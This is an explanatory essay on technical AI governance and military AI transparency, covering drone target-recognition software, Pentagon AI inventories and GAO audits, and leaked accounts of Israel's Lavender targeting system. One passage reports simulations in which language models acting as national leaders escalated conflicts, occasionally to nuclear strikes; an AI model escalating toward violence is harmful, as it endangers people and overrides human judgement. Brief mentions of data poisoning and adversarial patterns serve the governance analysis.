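# Transparency about military AI and what technical AI governance research can know and verify

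## What technical AI governance is and what it needs to know about states

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that draws on computer science, engineering and mathematics. AI governance is how governments, companies and international bodies make and enforce decisions about AI, and much of it is law, economics or diplomacy. The technical part supplies tools that lawyers and diplomats can't make themselves, such as a test of whether a model helps users break into computers, or a method for confirming that a company trained a model on the data it declared. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defined the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Soder and Wei used nearly the same words in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, which proposed a 2026 meeting of the field at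 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Reuel and colleagues see three uses for technical AI governance. It can identify problems that call for a rule. Tracking progress in AI video generation, for example, gives early warning of convincing deepfakes. It can also help policymakers choose between options, such as requiring developers to register their models or to disclose facts about them. Finally, it can make a rule enforceable, as when better testing methods let an outside auditor examine a model without seeing its inner workings.

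All of this is harder when the user of the AI is an army. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, writes that armed forces increasingly use AI for tasks including recruitment, training, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and targeting, and she expects military systems to stay highly classified. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records, but researchers and foreign governments have no such power over another country's armed forces, so it matters a lot which facts the research needs.

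### The capacities and targets, applied to drone video

Reuel and colleagues sort the field along two dimensions, targets and capacities. Targets are the parts of an AI system that governance can act on: data, compute (the computing power and hardware that train and run models), models and algorithms, and deployment (use in the real world). Capacities are what someone governing AI has to be able to do: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring. The first four capacities apply to each target separately, which gives sixteen combinations, while the last two apply across all targets. The paper lists open problems and 101 sample research questions under these headings.

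Software that recommends targets from drone video is a good test of the grid because it has a real example in Project Maven, which the US Defense Department approved in April 2017. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a startup won over the Pentagon's leadership by demonstrating a model it had trained on unclassified drone footage for $120,000. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Such software was attractive because there was so much video. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that a single drone produced many terabytes a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. By December the military had sent a first working product to the Middle East, and a week into combat trials the product identified people, vehicles and types of building with an accuracy of about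 80 percent, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Suppose a later system goes a step beyond finding objects and recommends a vehicle as a target to an officer, who decides. Software that makes recommendations while a human decides is called a decision-support system. This system's data are the footage and the labels that analysts attached to it. Its compute is the hardware that trained the model and the hardware that runs it near the front. Its deployment includes the officer, the procedure the officer follows and what happens to the vehicle.

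Assessment means evaluating a system, both its technical performance and its effects on people. A researcher would want the software's error rates for each type of object, terrain and altitude, as well as the mix of objects the drones actually film, because the mix affects what share of the flags are right. Suppose the software flags 80 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 20 percent of civilian ones. Over a battlefield where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 400 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so 80 percent of its flags are right. Over a city where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software flags 8 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so about 4 percent of its flags are right. The 80 percent figure that Trajectory Magazine relayed came with no test conditions, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how often an officer relying on such a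 system would be looking at the wrong vehicle.

Access means being able to interact with a system, sometimes including its internals, and to obtain related data. At a minimum, a researcher would need to run the drone software on footage they chose. To study its effects, they would also need logs of what the software recommended, what the officer saw, what the officer decided and how quickly. Even among civilian companies, Reuel and colleagues knew of no model provider that had made its logs of user interactions widely available. A military log would also reveal the positions of drones and the identities of people under surveillance.

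Verification is checking whether a claim about a system is true. One example is the claim that every copy of the software in the field is the version that passed its tests. Checking it requires a record of the tested version, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes), and trustworthy evidence of what the ground station is running now. Developers update AI products constantly, and Reuel and colleagues list tracking those updates as an unsolved problem for commercial models too.

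Security means protecting a system's components from theft, tampering and misuse. Researchers who study it are in an awkward position because the facts useful to them are the same ones an enemy would want: where the model's files are stored, who could slip altered footage into the training data, and what pattern painted on a roof would make the software mistake a truck for a bus.

Operationalization turns a principle into a technical requirement. If the principle is that an officer must exercise judgement, the requirement would specify how long the officer gets, what the screen has to show and when the software has to stop. Nobody can write that requirement sensibly without knowing how many recommendations arrive in an hour. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a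 principle that was only partly operationalized: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after model updates, but doesn't define how substantial an update has to be to trigger one.

Finally, ecosystem monitoring tracks who builds and uses AI, and with what effects. For the drone software, this would mean knowing which contractors supply it, which units and allied countries use it, and what has gone wrong. The OECD and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, maintain databases of AI incidents, but they compile them from news articles. If the software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and no journalist reports it, the incident won't appear in either database.

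### What follows from the paper's scope

Reuel and colleagues exclude government and public-sector use of AI from their paper's scope, so applying the grid to a military system extends it beyond its original purpose. Their catalogue is therefore not evidence either that the field needs military information or that it can do without it.

The exclusion also means that most of the mechanisms in the catalogue assume a developer or deployer on one side and a regulator, auditor or court, backed by the authority of the state, on the other. When a defence ministry runs the software, the state is the party under examination and may also be the only one with the power to order an examination. A scheme that works because the government can fine a company has no obvious counterpart here.

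The tools may still work on government systems. A hash, for example, identifies a file equally well whoever owns it. The catalogue also includes a role for states, since governments may need to verify other countries' compliance with international rules. The paper leaves out work that directly makes AI systems safer, even though it calls that work highly relevant to governance, so leaving a subject out doesn't imply that it's unimportant. Two years later, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) applied the paper's idea of ecosystem monitoring to governments.

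### Meanings of transparency

People who call for transparency in military AI can want different things. Some want an explainable model, one that specialists understand well enough to say why it produced a given output. Deep neural networks, the usual technology for recognising objects in video, are hard to explain in this way because each output results from a huge number of small calculations that mean nothing individually. One workaround is to train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network's predictions, and then examine that model instead. But as Marijan points out, the simpler model is an approximation and may give only a snapshot of what goes on inside the network.

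Internal transparency means that a military's own operators, commanders and auditors can understand and examine a system. Experts disagree about how much they need to understand. Marijan reports the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood's view that a commander needs to know when a system will work correctly and when it won't, and can leave explanations to the designers. She partly agrees, but adds that after a suspected war crime, investigators need enough of an explanation to tell a malfunction from a bad human decision. The US National Academies make a related distinction between display transparency, which shows the operator what the system is doing in real time, and explainability, which provides the reasons afterward. For the officer watching drone video, display transparency might be a box around the vehicle with a confidence score, and explainability might be a record that lets an investigator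 reconstruct the recommendation a month later. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes routine practices for internal transparency, in which developers hand over documents stating the model's intended use and known limitations, and the unit logs performance so that anomalies trigger a new evaluation.

External transparency means that people outside the military, such as other states, legislators, researchers or the public, get information about a system or its use. Marijan is fairly pessimistic about this. She thinks armed forces will readily accept measures that help their own operators, but that evaluation or certification by outsiders isn't possible in the near term.

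A ministry can easily have one of these without the others. It could publish its model in full and still have no one, including its own officers, who can explain a recommendation. Or it could run excellent internal audits and publish nothing. So a government that promises its military AI will be "transparent" to its own personnel has made a real commitment, but it hasn't promised outsiders anything.

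### Verification, monitoring and the cost of openness

Verification means judging whether a specific rule is being followed or a specific claim is true. Monitoring is the collection of information over time, and it can start without a rule or claim to check. If a ministry declares that an officer reviews every recommendation, an inspector who samples the logs to check this is doing verification. A researcher who counts the recommendations each month to see whether use is growing is monitoring.

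This distinction matters for military AI because binding rules are scarce. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy such systems. Without such rules, verification can only check states' own statements, while monitoring can still go ahead. Once a rule exists, verification and monitoring support each other. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that states would have to agree on which components of a model to open for inspection: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), code, training data or logs. They argue that states would also need monitoring systems, because an agreement to share components doesn't by itself show that a dangerous capability is absent.

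Each of those components could help an adversary. Logs detailed enough to prove that officers review each recommendation might also show where the drones fly and what they miss, and Marijan warns that openness about how a system works could reveal ways to poison its data or disrupt it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that demonstrates compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses. Fujimoto and Benz treat it as a common objection to arms control, citing the political scientists Coe and Vaynman.

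### How far the research depends on facts about military use

Technical AI governance arguably needs information about how states use military AI in order to build threat models, design tests and assess the effects of rules.

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which route, and with what result. The model in the drone software might confuse tractors with launchers. It might be decent, but officers might approve its suggestions without looking, or an enemy might have learned to fool it. The first problem calls for better training data, the second for a slower procedure, and the third for a model that is harder to fool. Money spent on the wrong remedy is mostly wasted. Finding out which problem happens most requires information about how the software is used. Even for AI in general, Reuel and colleagues call detailed threat models relatively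 underexplored. They also note that public incident databases leave out details such as which safeguards were in place, which makes the causes of incidents harder to work out.

Testing runs into the same difficulty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but validated only in temperate Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics, and repeatedly tuning it to pass the European tests can make that worse. An outsider who doesn't know where a military flies its drones can't pick the right footage to test with. Operators' behavior is also hard to reproduce, because people under time pressure often defer to flawed recommendations, and laboratory volunteers aren't under that pressure.

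A rule might require officers to spend at least a minute on each recommendation so that they reject more of the bad ones. Testing whether the rule works requires the rejection rates before and after it took effect, and an independent way to tell which recommendations were bad. Written confirmation that every officer waited a minute would show that they complied, but not whether they rejected more bad recommendations.

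One can reply that a large share of the field's work doesn't require knowing military secrets, and there are good examples. One way to check where an AI chip is located is to have trusted servers send it a signal and time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Making the method hard to cheat is an open engineering problem, but it's the same problem whether the chip analyses drone video or recommends films. One of the six papers in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's round-up of its governance team's work for the ICML workshop, examines how far developers could evade controls on compute by spreading a training run across separate sites. Answering that question doesn't require military secrets either.

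Rival states could do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, help a competitor catch up, leak sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. It also notes that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

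The reply seems right for building tools. It's weaker when researchers use the results to draw conclusions about armed forces, as evaluations of public models show. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues prompted five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as national decision-makers in a simulated world, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree early on, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These findings are useful, and nobody needed a security clearance to produce them. But Fujimoto and Benz also argue that if militaries deployed such models today, no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced. Simulations in which researchers gave the models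 the role of national leaders are limited support for that claim. Researchers lack information about whether a real ministry gives a language model anything like that role, what instructions it gives the model, and who checks the output.

A similar limit applies to standards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards for validating AI weapons, and they point out that states could agree on these without disclosing sensitive details, because each government would run the tests with its own personnel. This would probably improve the weapons, but other countries would have only each government's word that its weapons had passed. Cryptography might help. Reuel and colleagues discuss methods for proving that a deployed model is the one an auditor examined without revealing the model, though these methods still require too much computation for large models. Even a perfect proof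 would only connect the deployed software to the audit, and would not show whether the audit had used footage from the wrong terrain.

How much researchers need to know about military practice depends on the question. Locating chips and protecting model files require very little such knowledge, while judging the effects of the drone software, or of a rule, requires a great deal. Researchers can sometimes learn about a state's use of AI without its permission. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, the detector flagged almost nothing. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing, and in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, the average share of flagged text was about 10 percent.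 The method needs no cooperation from any government, which is useful because the Defense Department is exempt from the rule requiring US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. But detectors can be fooled, independent evidence of this one's accuracy in Chinese is limited, and its maker helped to fund the study. A larger limitation is that the method only detects AI-assisted writing, which is unlikely to show whether an army lets software pick out vehicles to strike.

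## What the Pentagon reports about its AI, and what its auditors found

Most US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI use cases, the specific ways they use AI, such as analysing medical scans or translating documents. President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. For the latest round, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to send OMB their inventories and until 28 January 2026 to post the releasable entries online as a machine-readable file.

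The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to do either. OMB also excludes AI at any agency when it is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes both systems for commanding military forces and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. If Congress repealed the Pentagon's exemption, this second exclusion would still apply, so the department would have to list the software it uses for hiring or for maintaining trucks but could leave out software that recommends targets. Civilian agencies can also withhold entries from the public, on grounds such as those in freedom-of-information law, but OMB forbids withholding them to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

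The Pentagon does have to publish a summary of each waiver it grants from OMB's minimum safeguards for a particular use of AI. Only the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. In its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, reported no waivers. This is weak evidence about weapons, because the safeguards don't cover national security systems. The same statement described an internal inventory in line with what other agencies have to compile, but the department doesn't publish it.

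The EU's AI Act also excludes military AI, but defines the exclusion differently. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The type of organisation doesn't matter, so a contractor gets the same exclusion as an army. The Act also doesn't apply to a system that isn't on the EU market if its output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells one image-recognition system to both an army and a police force has to comply with the Act, and a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian or police work.

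The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but its army's defence work would still be excluded.

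The American exemption depends on who runs the software, whereas the EU's depends on its purpose. The AI Act arguably covers a program that screens applicants for civilian jobs at a European defence ministry, but the Pentagon doesn't have to list an identical program publicly.

### GAO's audit of October 2026

Much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's AI as a whole comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 at the request of a Senate committee, gives officials' count of 378 AI use cases on the department's internal list as of February 2026. The officials were still collecting information and thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

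The audit covered Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on five ethical principles from 2020 and six "foundational tenets" from 2021, which cover subjects such as governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, and system requirements. In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a plan with 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were incomplete, so about 55 percent were finished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own schedule, which called for 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025, in September 2025. The department was still 21 points short about six months after that deadline.

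The 55 percent figure refers only to tasks. CDAO tracked whether offices had finished their assignments but, according to the same blog's account of the audit, had no way to measure whether Responsible AI was being put into practice. An office could finish its task by writing a policy, even if no developer read it.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was responsible for advancing the plan, had few staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had moved CDAO, which previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

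The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its different parts are supposed to share information. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for using generative AI responsibly. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, reports that officials from four of the department's services and agencies told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council is meeting again but still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thought it could lapse again.

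GAO recommended writing a charter for the council and addressing the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. Both are still open, and GAO set no date for completing them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce.

### The survey of ten uses

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. The components were the department's five armed services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

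Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their use case matched the Responsible AI tenets. Requirements formally state what a system must do, so developers build to them and testers test against them. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs hadn't. The components did better on governance. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

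Some of the written comments are more useful than the totals. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, which is presumably where some of the riskier uses are. An Air Force respondent complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is a failure of internal transparency, because the military's own staff couldn't examine what they had bought.

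GAO warned that the sample can't show how common any of this is across the department. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten cases at random from the 378, finding four with no matching requirement would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all use cases (roughly 45 to 280) lacking one. The true uncertainty is greater because the sample wasn't random. Each component supplied one case, so the Army counted for as much as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, however many more systems the Army has. If the components had any say in which case to present, they probably avoided their most embarrassing ones.

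The survey can still refute general claims. If an official said that the tenets shape the requirements of every military AI system, four counterexamples would be enough to disprove this, at least for the time when the respondents answered. The survey can also suggest problems to look for elsewhere, such as tools that don't run on classified networks.

But a missing requirement doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, since its developers may have tested it thoroughly without being required to. A respondent who doesn't know about monitoring may work on a system that other people monitor well. The survey for the October 2026 audit closed on 14 August 2025, five months before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and for models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. It therefore can't show whether the push for speed weakened the safeguards.

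### What had changed since 2022

GAO had reviewed the Pentagon's inventory once before, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It found that the department had begun to list its AI activities but had left out the classified ones, which officials said later phases would address. GAO also found that the department had no overall plan for completing the list. It made seven recommendations, and the department accepted them all.

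GAO now counts six of the seven recommendations as implemented, including the one about the inventory. It closed that one after the department supplied a roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates, but officials were still gathering entries for the inventory in February 2026. Readers also can't tell from the figure of 378 how far the department has got with classified uses.

The seventh recommendation was to define who is responsible for what when the department's organisations work together on AI. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter for CDAO within weeks and a directive on these roles afterwards. The charter came out that November, but the directive hadn't appeared by August 2025. In August 2026 officials estimated they would finish by April 2027, five years after agreeing to do it. This delay is a reason to be cautious about the department's emailed agreement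 of October 2026, particularly since the council's missing charter is a smaller version of the same problem.

The 2022 document is the public version of a sensitive report that GAO had issued a month earlier. Before publishing it, GAO removed whatever the department deemed sensitive. This arrangement is normal and probably unavoidable, but it gives the audited department a large say in what the public can read about the audit, and readers can't judge how much is missing.

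### What a published inventory makes possible

A civilian inventory is a spreadsheet with one row for each use. The columns give the stage of development, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, its data, and whether it handles personal information. For a deployed use that the agency considers high-impact, further columns cover testing before deployment, independent review, ongoing monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, and a way for affected people to appeal.

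A researcher can use the inventory to find every high-impact system whose agency says it did no testing, sort by vendor to see how much the government depends on one company, or follow a single system from year to year. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, noted that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that can recognise faces, was in the 2023 inventory but not on the Justice Department's 2024 list. The FBI may have stopped using it, or someone may have reclassified or forgotten it. The inventory doesn't show which, but it gives a reporter a specific question to ask.

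Outsiders can also use published data to resolve conflicting claims quickly. GovExec (2026) reported that civilian use cases rose 105 percent in 2025, whereas FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70 percent. Both used the same 2025 total of about 3,600, but GovExec compared it with the 1,757 uses first reported for 2024, and FedScoop evidently used a later, corrected count of 2,133.

The inventories also help auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used those of 11 agencies to show that generative AI uses had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO could also tell that about 61 percent of these uses supported internal work such as writing and searching for information, and that for 30 percent, someone had only stated a need. Total reported AI uses fell at the Energy Department and NASA. Officials there attributed the fall to new guidance that clarified the definition of research,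 so it didn't mean that the agencies had stopped using AI.

The Pentagon's total supports none of this. A translation tool and a targeting system may each count as one use, and so may an abandoned prototype and a chatbot for the whole workforce. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* relayed a claim by Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, that its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million users by June 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 use cases for 2025, more than the Pentagon's 378. That doesn't mean the health department uses more AI than the armed forces, and the two totals aren't enough to work out how misleading the comparison is.

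Civilian inventories also have many faults. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information on every use, and that two had listed things that were not AI. Even a complete entry would not be enough for someone studying drone software that recommends targets, because it would show whether the software had been tested but not its error rates. Inventories are mostly useful for ecosystem monitoring and for deciding what to investigate next.

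### Oversight by people with clearances

One can argue that the public doesn't need this information, because publishing it would add a security risk and not much accountability. A published inventory of which commands use AI, and for what, would help foreign intelligence services choose their targets. Auditors and legislators with security clearances can already examine the same facts without passing them on. They also have more power than researchers, since GAO has a legal right to most agency records and Congress decides the budget.

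The 2026 audit provides some support for this. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command answered GAO's questions, though they would be unlikely to answer a university's. GAO then published findings unfavorable to the department, including the seven empty positions. No outside researcher had established anything comparable about the department's internal safeguards.

The findings also show that clearances have a limit, because they only give auditors access to what an office knows. Three respondents didn't know whether their systems would be monitored, and CDAO couldn't hand over measurements of Responsible AI that it had never made. Declassifying every file would not have produced the answers. A mandatory inventory might do more, even a secret one, because somebody would have to find out whether a system is monitored before filling in the form. The gaps in the civilian lists are a reason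 not to expect too much from this, though missing entries are at least easy to spot.

Even when auditors have access, their findings depend on what they choose to examine. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…* (2024) was originally meant to cover how CDAO made policy and how it bought and developed AI. The Inspector General found that basic policy documents were overdue, including a charter due in June 2022 that was still a draft two years later, and so limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, leaving purchasing and development for a possible future one. This choice was defensible, but it meant that another review with inside access was about paperwork. Congress cannot learn how accurately any particular system works from this evaluation or from the published findings of GAO's 2026 audit. Classified reviews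 may well cover this, but if they do, the public cannot know whether anyone acted on them.

Confidential oversight has also been slow. GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and its survey answers were 14 months old when GAO published them. GenAI.mil, which has 1.5 million users, didn't exist when the survey closed. GAO can only recommend changes. In 2023 it recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce, and by September 2025 it had received no new information on this. Congress can give such recommendations force by writing them into law or tying funding to them, as GAO has now suggested, but in these cases it mostly hadn't.

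Legislators rely heavily on what the department tells them, and AI now writes some of it. Michael described loading his papers into the system and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of the 200 that staff would have needed. Staff who spend 200 hours on a report will sometimes notice that a figure is wrong or that nobody has done the work it describes. An AI summary of existing papers is less likely to reveal such problems, although the report Michael described might be perfectly accurate.

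Agencies can publish some information about AI uses they keep secret, and OMB's rule on waivers already requires it. When an agency waives a safeguard for a secret use case, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many safeguards it waived for each. The Pentagon could similarly publish how many of its 378 uses are in operation, how many it has tested, and how many have someone assigned to monitor them, without naming any system. It could also publish full inventory entries for payroll, maintenance and other office software, as civilian agencies do. A foreign military would learn very little from this, and Congress and researchers would have a baseline to compare with next year's numbers.

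The usual objection is that harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one, but this applies much less to a table of totals than to a stream of declassified documents. Josh Wallin, who studies defence AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised it about a related project, a pilot that will use AI to manage classification. The deputy defense secretary ordered the pilot on 5 October 2026. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department plans a small deployment within six months. If that works, the system will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. According to the memo ordering the pilot, current procedures cause incorrect classifications and delay the release of information. Wallin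 agreed that over-classification is a real problem and that automation could help, but he warned that software could also misclassify things faster, and that quicker declassification would give an adversary more fragments to piece together.

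## Israel's targeting software in Gaza, known through leaks

GAO's auditors counted the empty posts in a Pentagon office but published little about how officers use any particular targeting system. By contrast, officers who say they used Israel's targeting software in Gaza have described their working days in detail, while the Israeli military has released very little about the software. Most of these officers spoke to one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine, an independent magazine run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

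Abraham's first investigation, *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (2023), came out on 30 November 2023, less than two months after Hamas's attack on Israel and the start of the war. It reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings, to generate more potential targets than ever before. In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, which marks people. The article relied on six unnamed intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

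### From data to an approved strike

The Gospel marks structures that the army says militants operate from. The army had mentioned the Gospel in its own publications, but Abraham's account of Lavender has far more detail on how software uses data to select a target.

According to the six officers, Lavender starts from surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it examples of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software picked out characteristics they shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham's examples of these characteristics, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, come from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book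 doesn't mention Lavender by name, so Lavender may not use these characteristics.

People chose the score above which someone became a potential target, and an officer then had to approve each target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each, only to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that pace, one officer could review 37,000 people, the most that Lavender marked, in about 206 hours.

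Other programs linked the marked people to their family homes. One, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a person came home. An officer then marked the house for bombing, subject to a limit on expected civilian deaths. Two officers said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. On this account, Lavender is a decision-support system, but human approval was close to a formality.

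### What the military disputes

The Guardian published the same six officers' accounts, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

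The accounts may conflict partly because officers under pressure didn't always follow a directive to examine every target. But the officers also said that about two weeks into the war the army changed the rules, giving sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists with no requirement to look at the underlying intelligence. The two accounts of the rules can't both be true, because the IDF said that independent examination is required and that its legal policy on who counts as a target didn't change during the war.

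The denial that the army tries to predict who is a militant is hard to believe as a general claim. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The lecturer described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The denial may be narrower than it sounds, because the army may have stopped using that software by October 2023, or the software's scores may have gone into the database that the IDF described.

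Independent sources also support the claim that the IDF preset limits on civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, a September 2026 article sympathetic to the military, also refers to an IDF formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, and adds that meeting it never leads to automatic approval. It's fairly safe to conclude that such limits existed, but how much thought officers gave to strikes within them is still disputed.

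Other details have much less support. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, although other officers agreed that the sole check on junior targets was whether they were male. The officers also disagreed about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that the army put tens of thousands of people from Lavender's lists into its home-tracking software a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. They may have worked in different units and seen different parts of the campaign, in which case neither could describe what the whole army did.

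The number of articles about Lavender makes the evidence look broader than it is, because many of them trace back to the same six people. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports about harm from AI, lists +972 Magazine's article among several about a single incident. Press summaries of the military's position can also mislead. UPI (2024) reported that Israel had "defended its use of Lavender, an artificial intelligence software" when a military spokesman responded to the Guardian. A reader might see this as an admission that Lavender uses AI, which the IDF's statement denies.

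### What "10 percent" could mean

The best-known numbers in Abraham's investigation are the 37,000 people marked and an error rate of about 10 percent. Four of the officers gave the figure of 37,000. The error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff reportedly made before the army approved Lavender's wider use. They manually examined a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and judged about 90 percent of the selections correct. Ynet, an Israeli news site, repeated a similar description from the Guardian.

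The most natural reading is that 10 percent of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, didn't belong there. The figure can't mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10 percent of Gaza's civilians, because that would be more than 200,000 people and the list had only 37,000. If 3,700 entries were wrong, the software wrongly marked about 0.16 percent of civilians. A defender of Lavender could describe this same result by saying that it cleared 99.8 percent of civilians, and a critic by saying that one in ten people on the list was there by mistake.

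However, the staff measured how often they disagreed with the software, which equals the error rate only if the staff were always right. They may have relied on the same phone records as the software and made the same mistakes. The error rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. According to Abraham, the check was about "affiliation with Hamas", whereas B. spoke of membership in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so police officers and civil defence workers could count as affiliated without being fighters. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the internal security ministry. If a fifth of the people whom the staff confirmed were civilian employees of this kind, that would add 6,660 errors to the original 3,700, and 28 percent of the list of 37,000 would be wrong.

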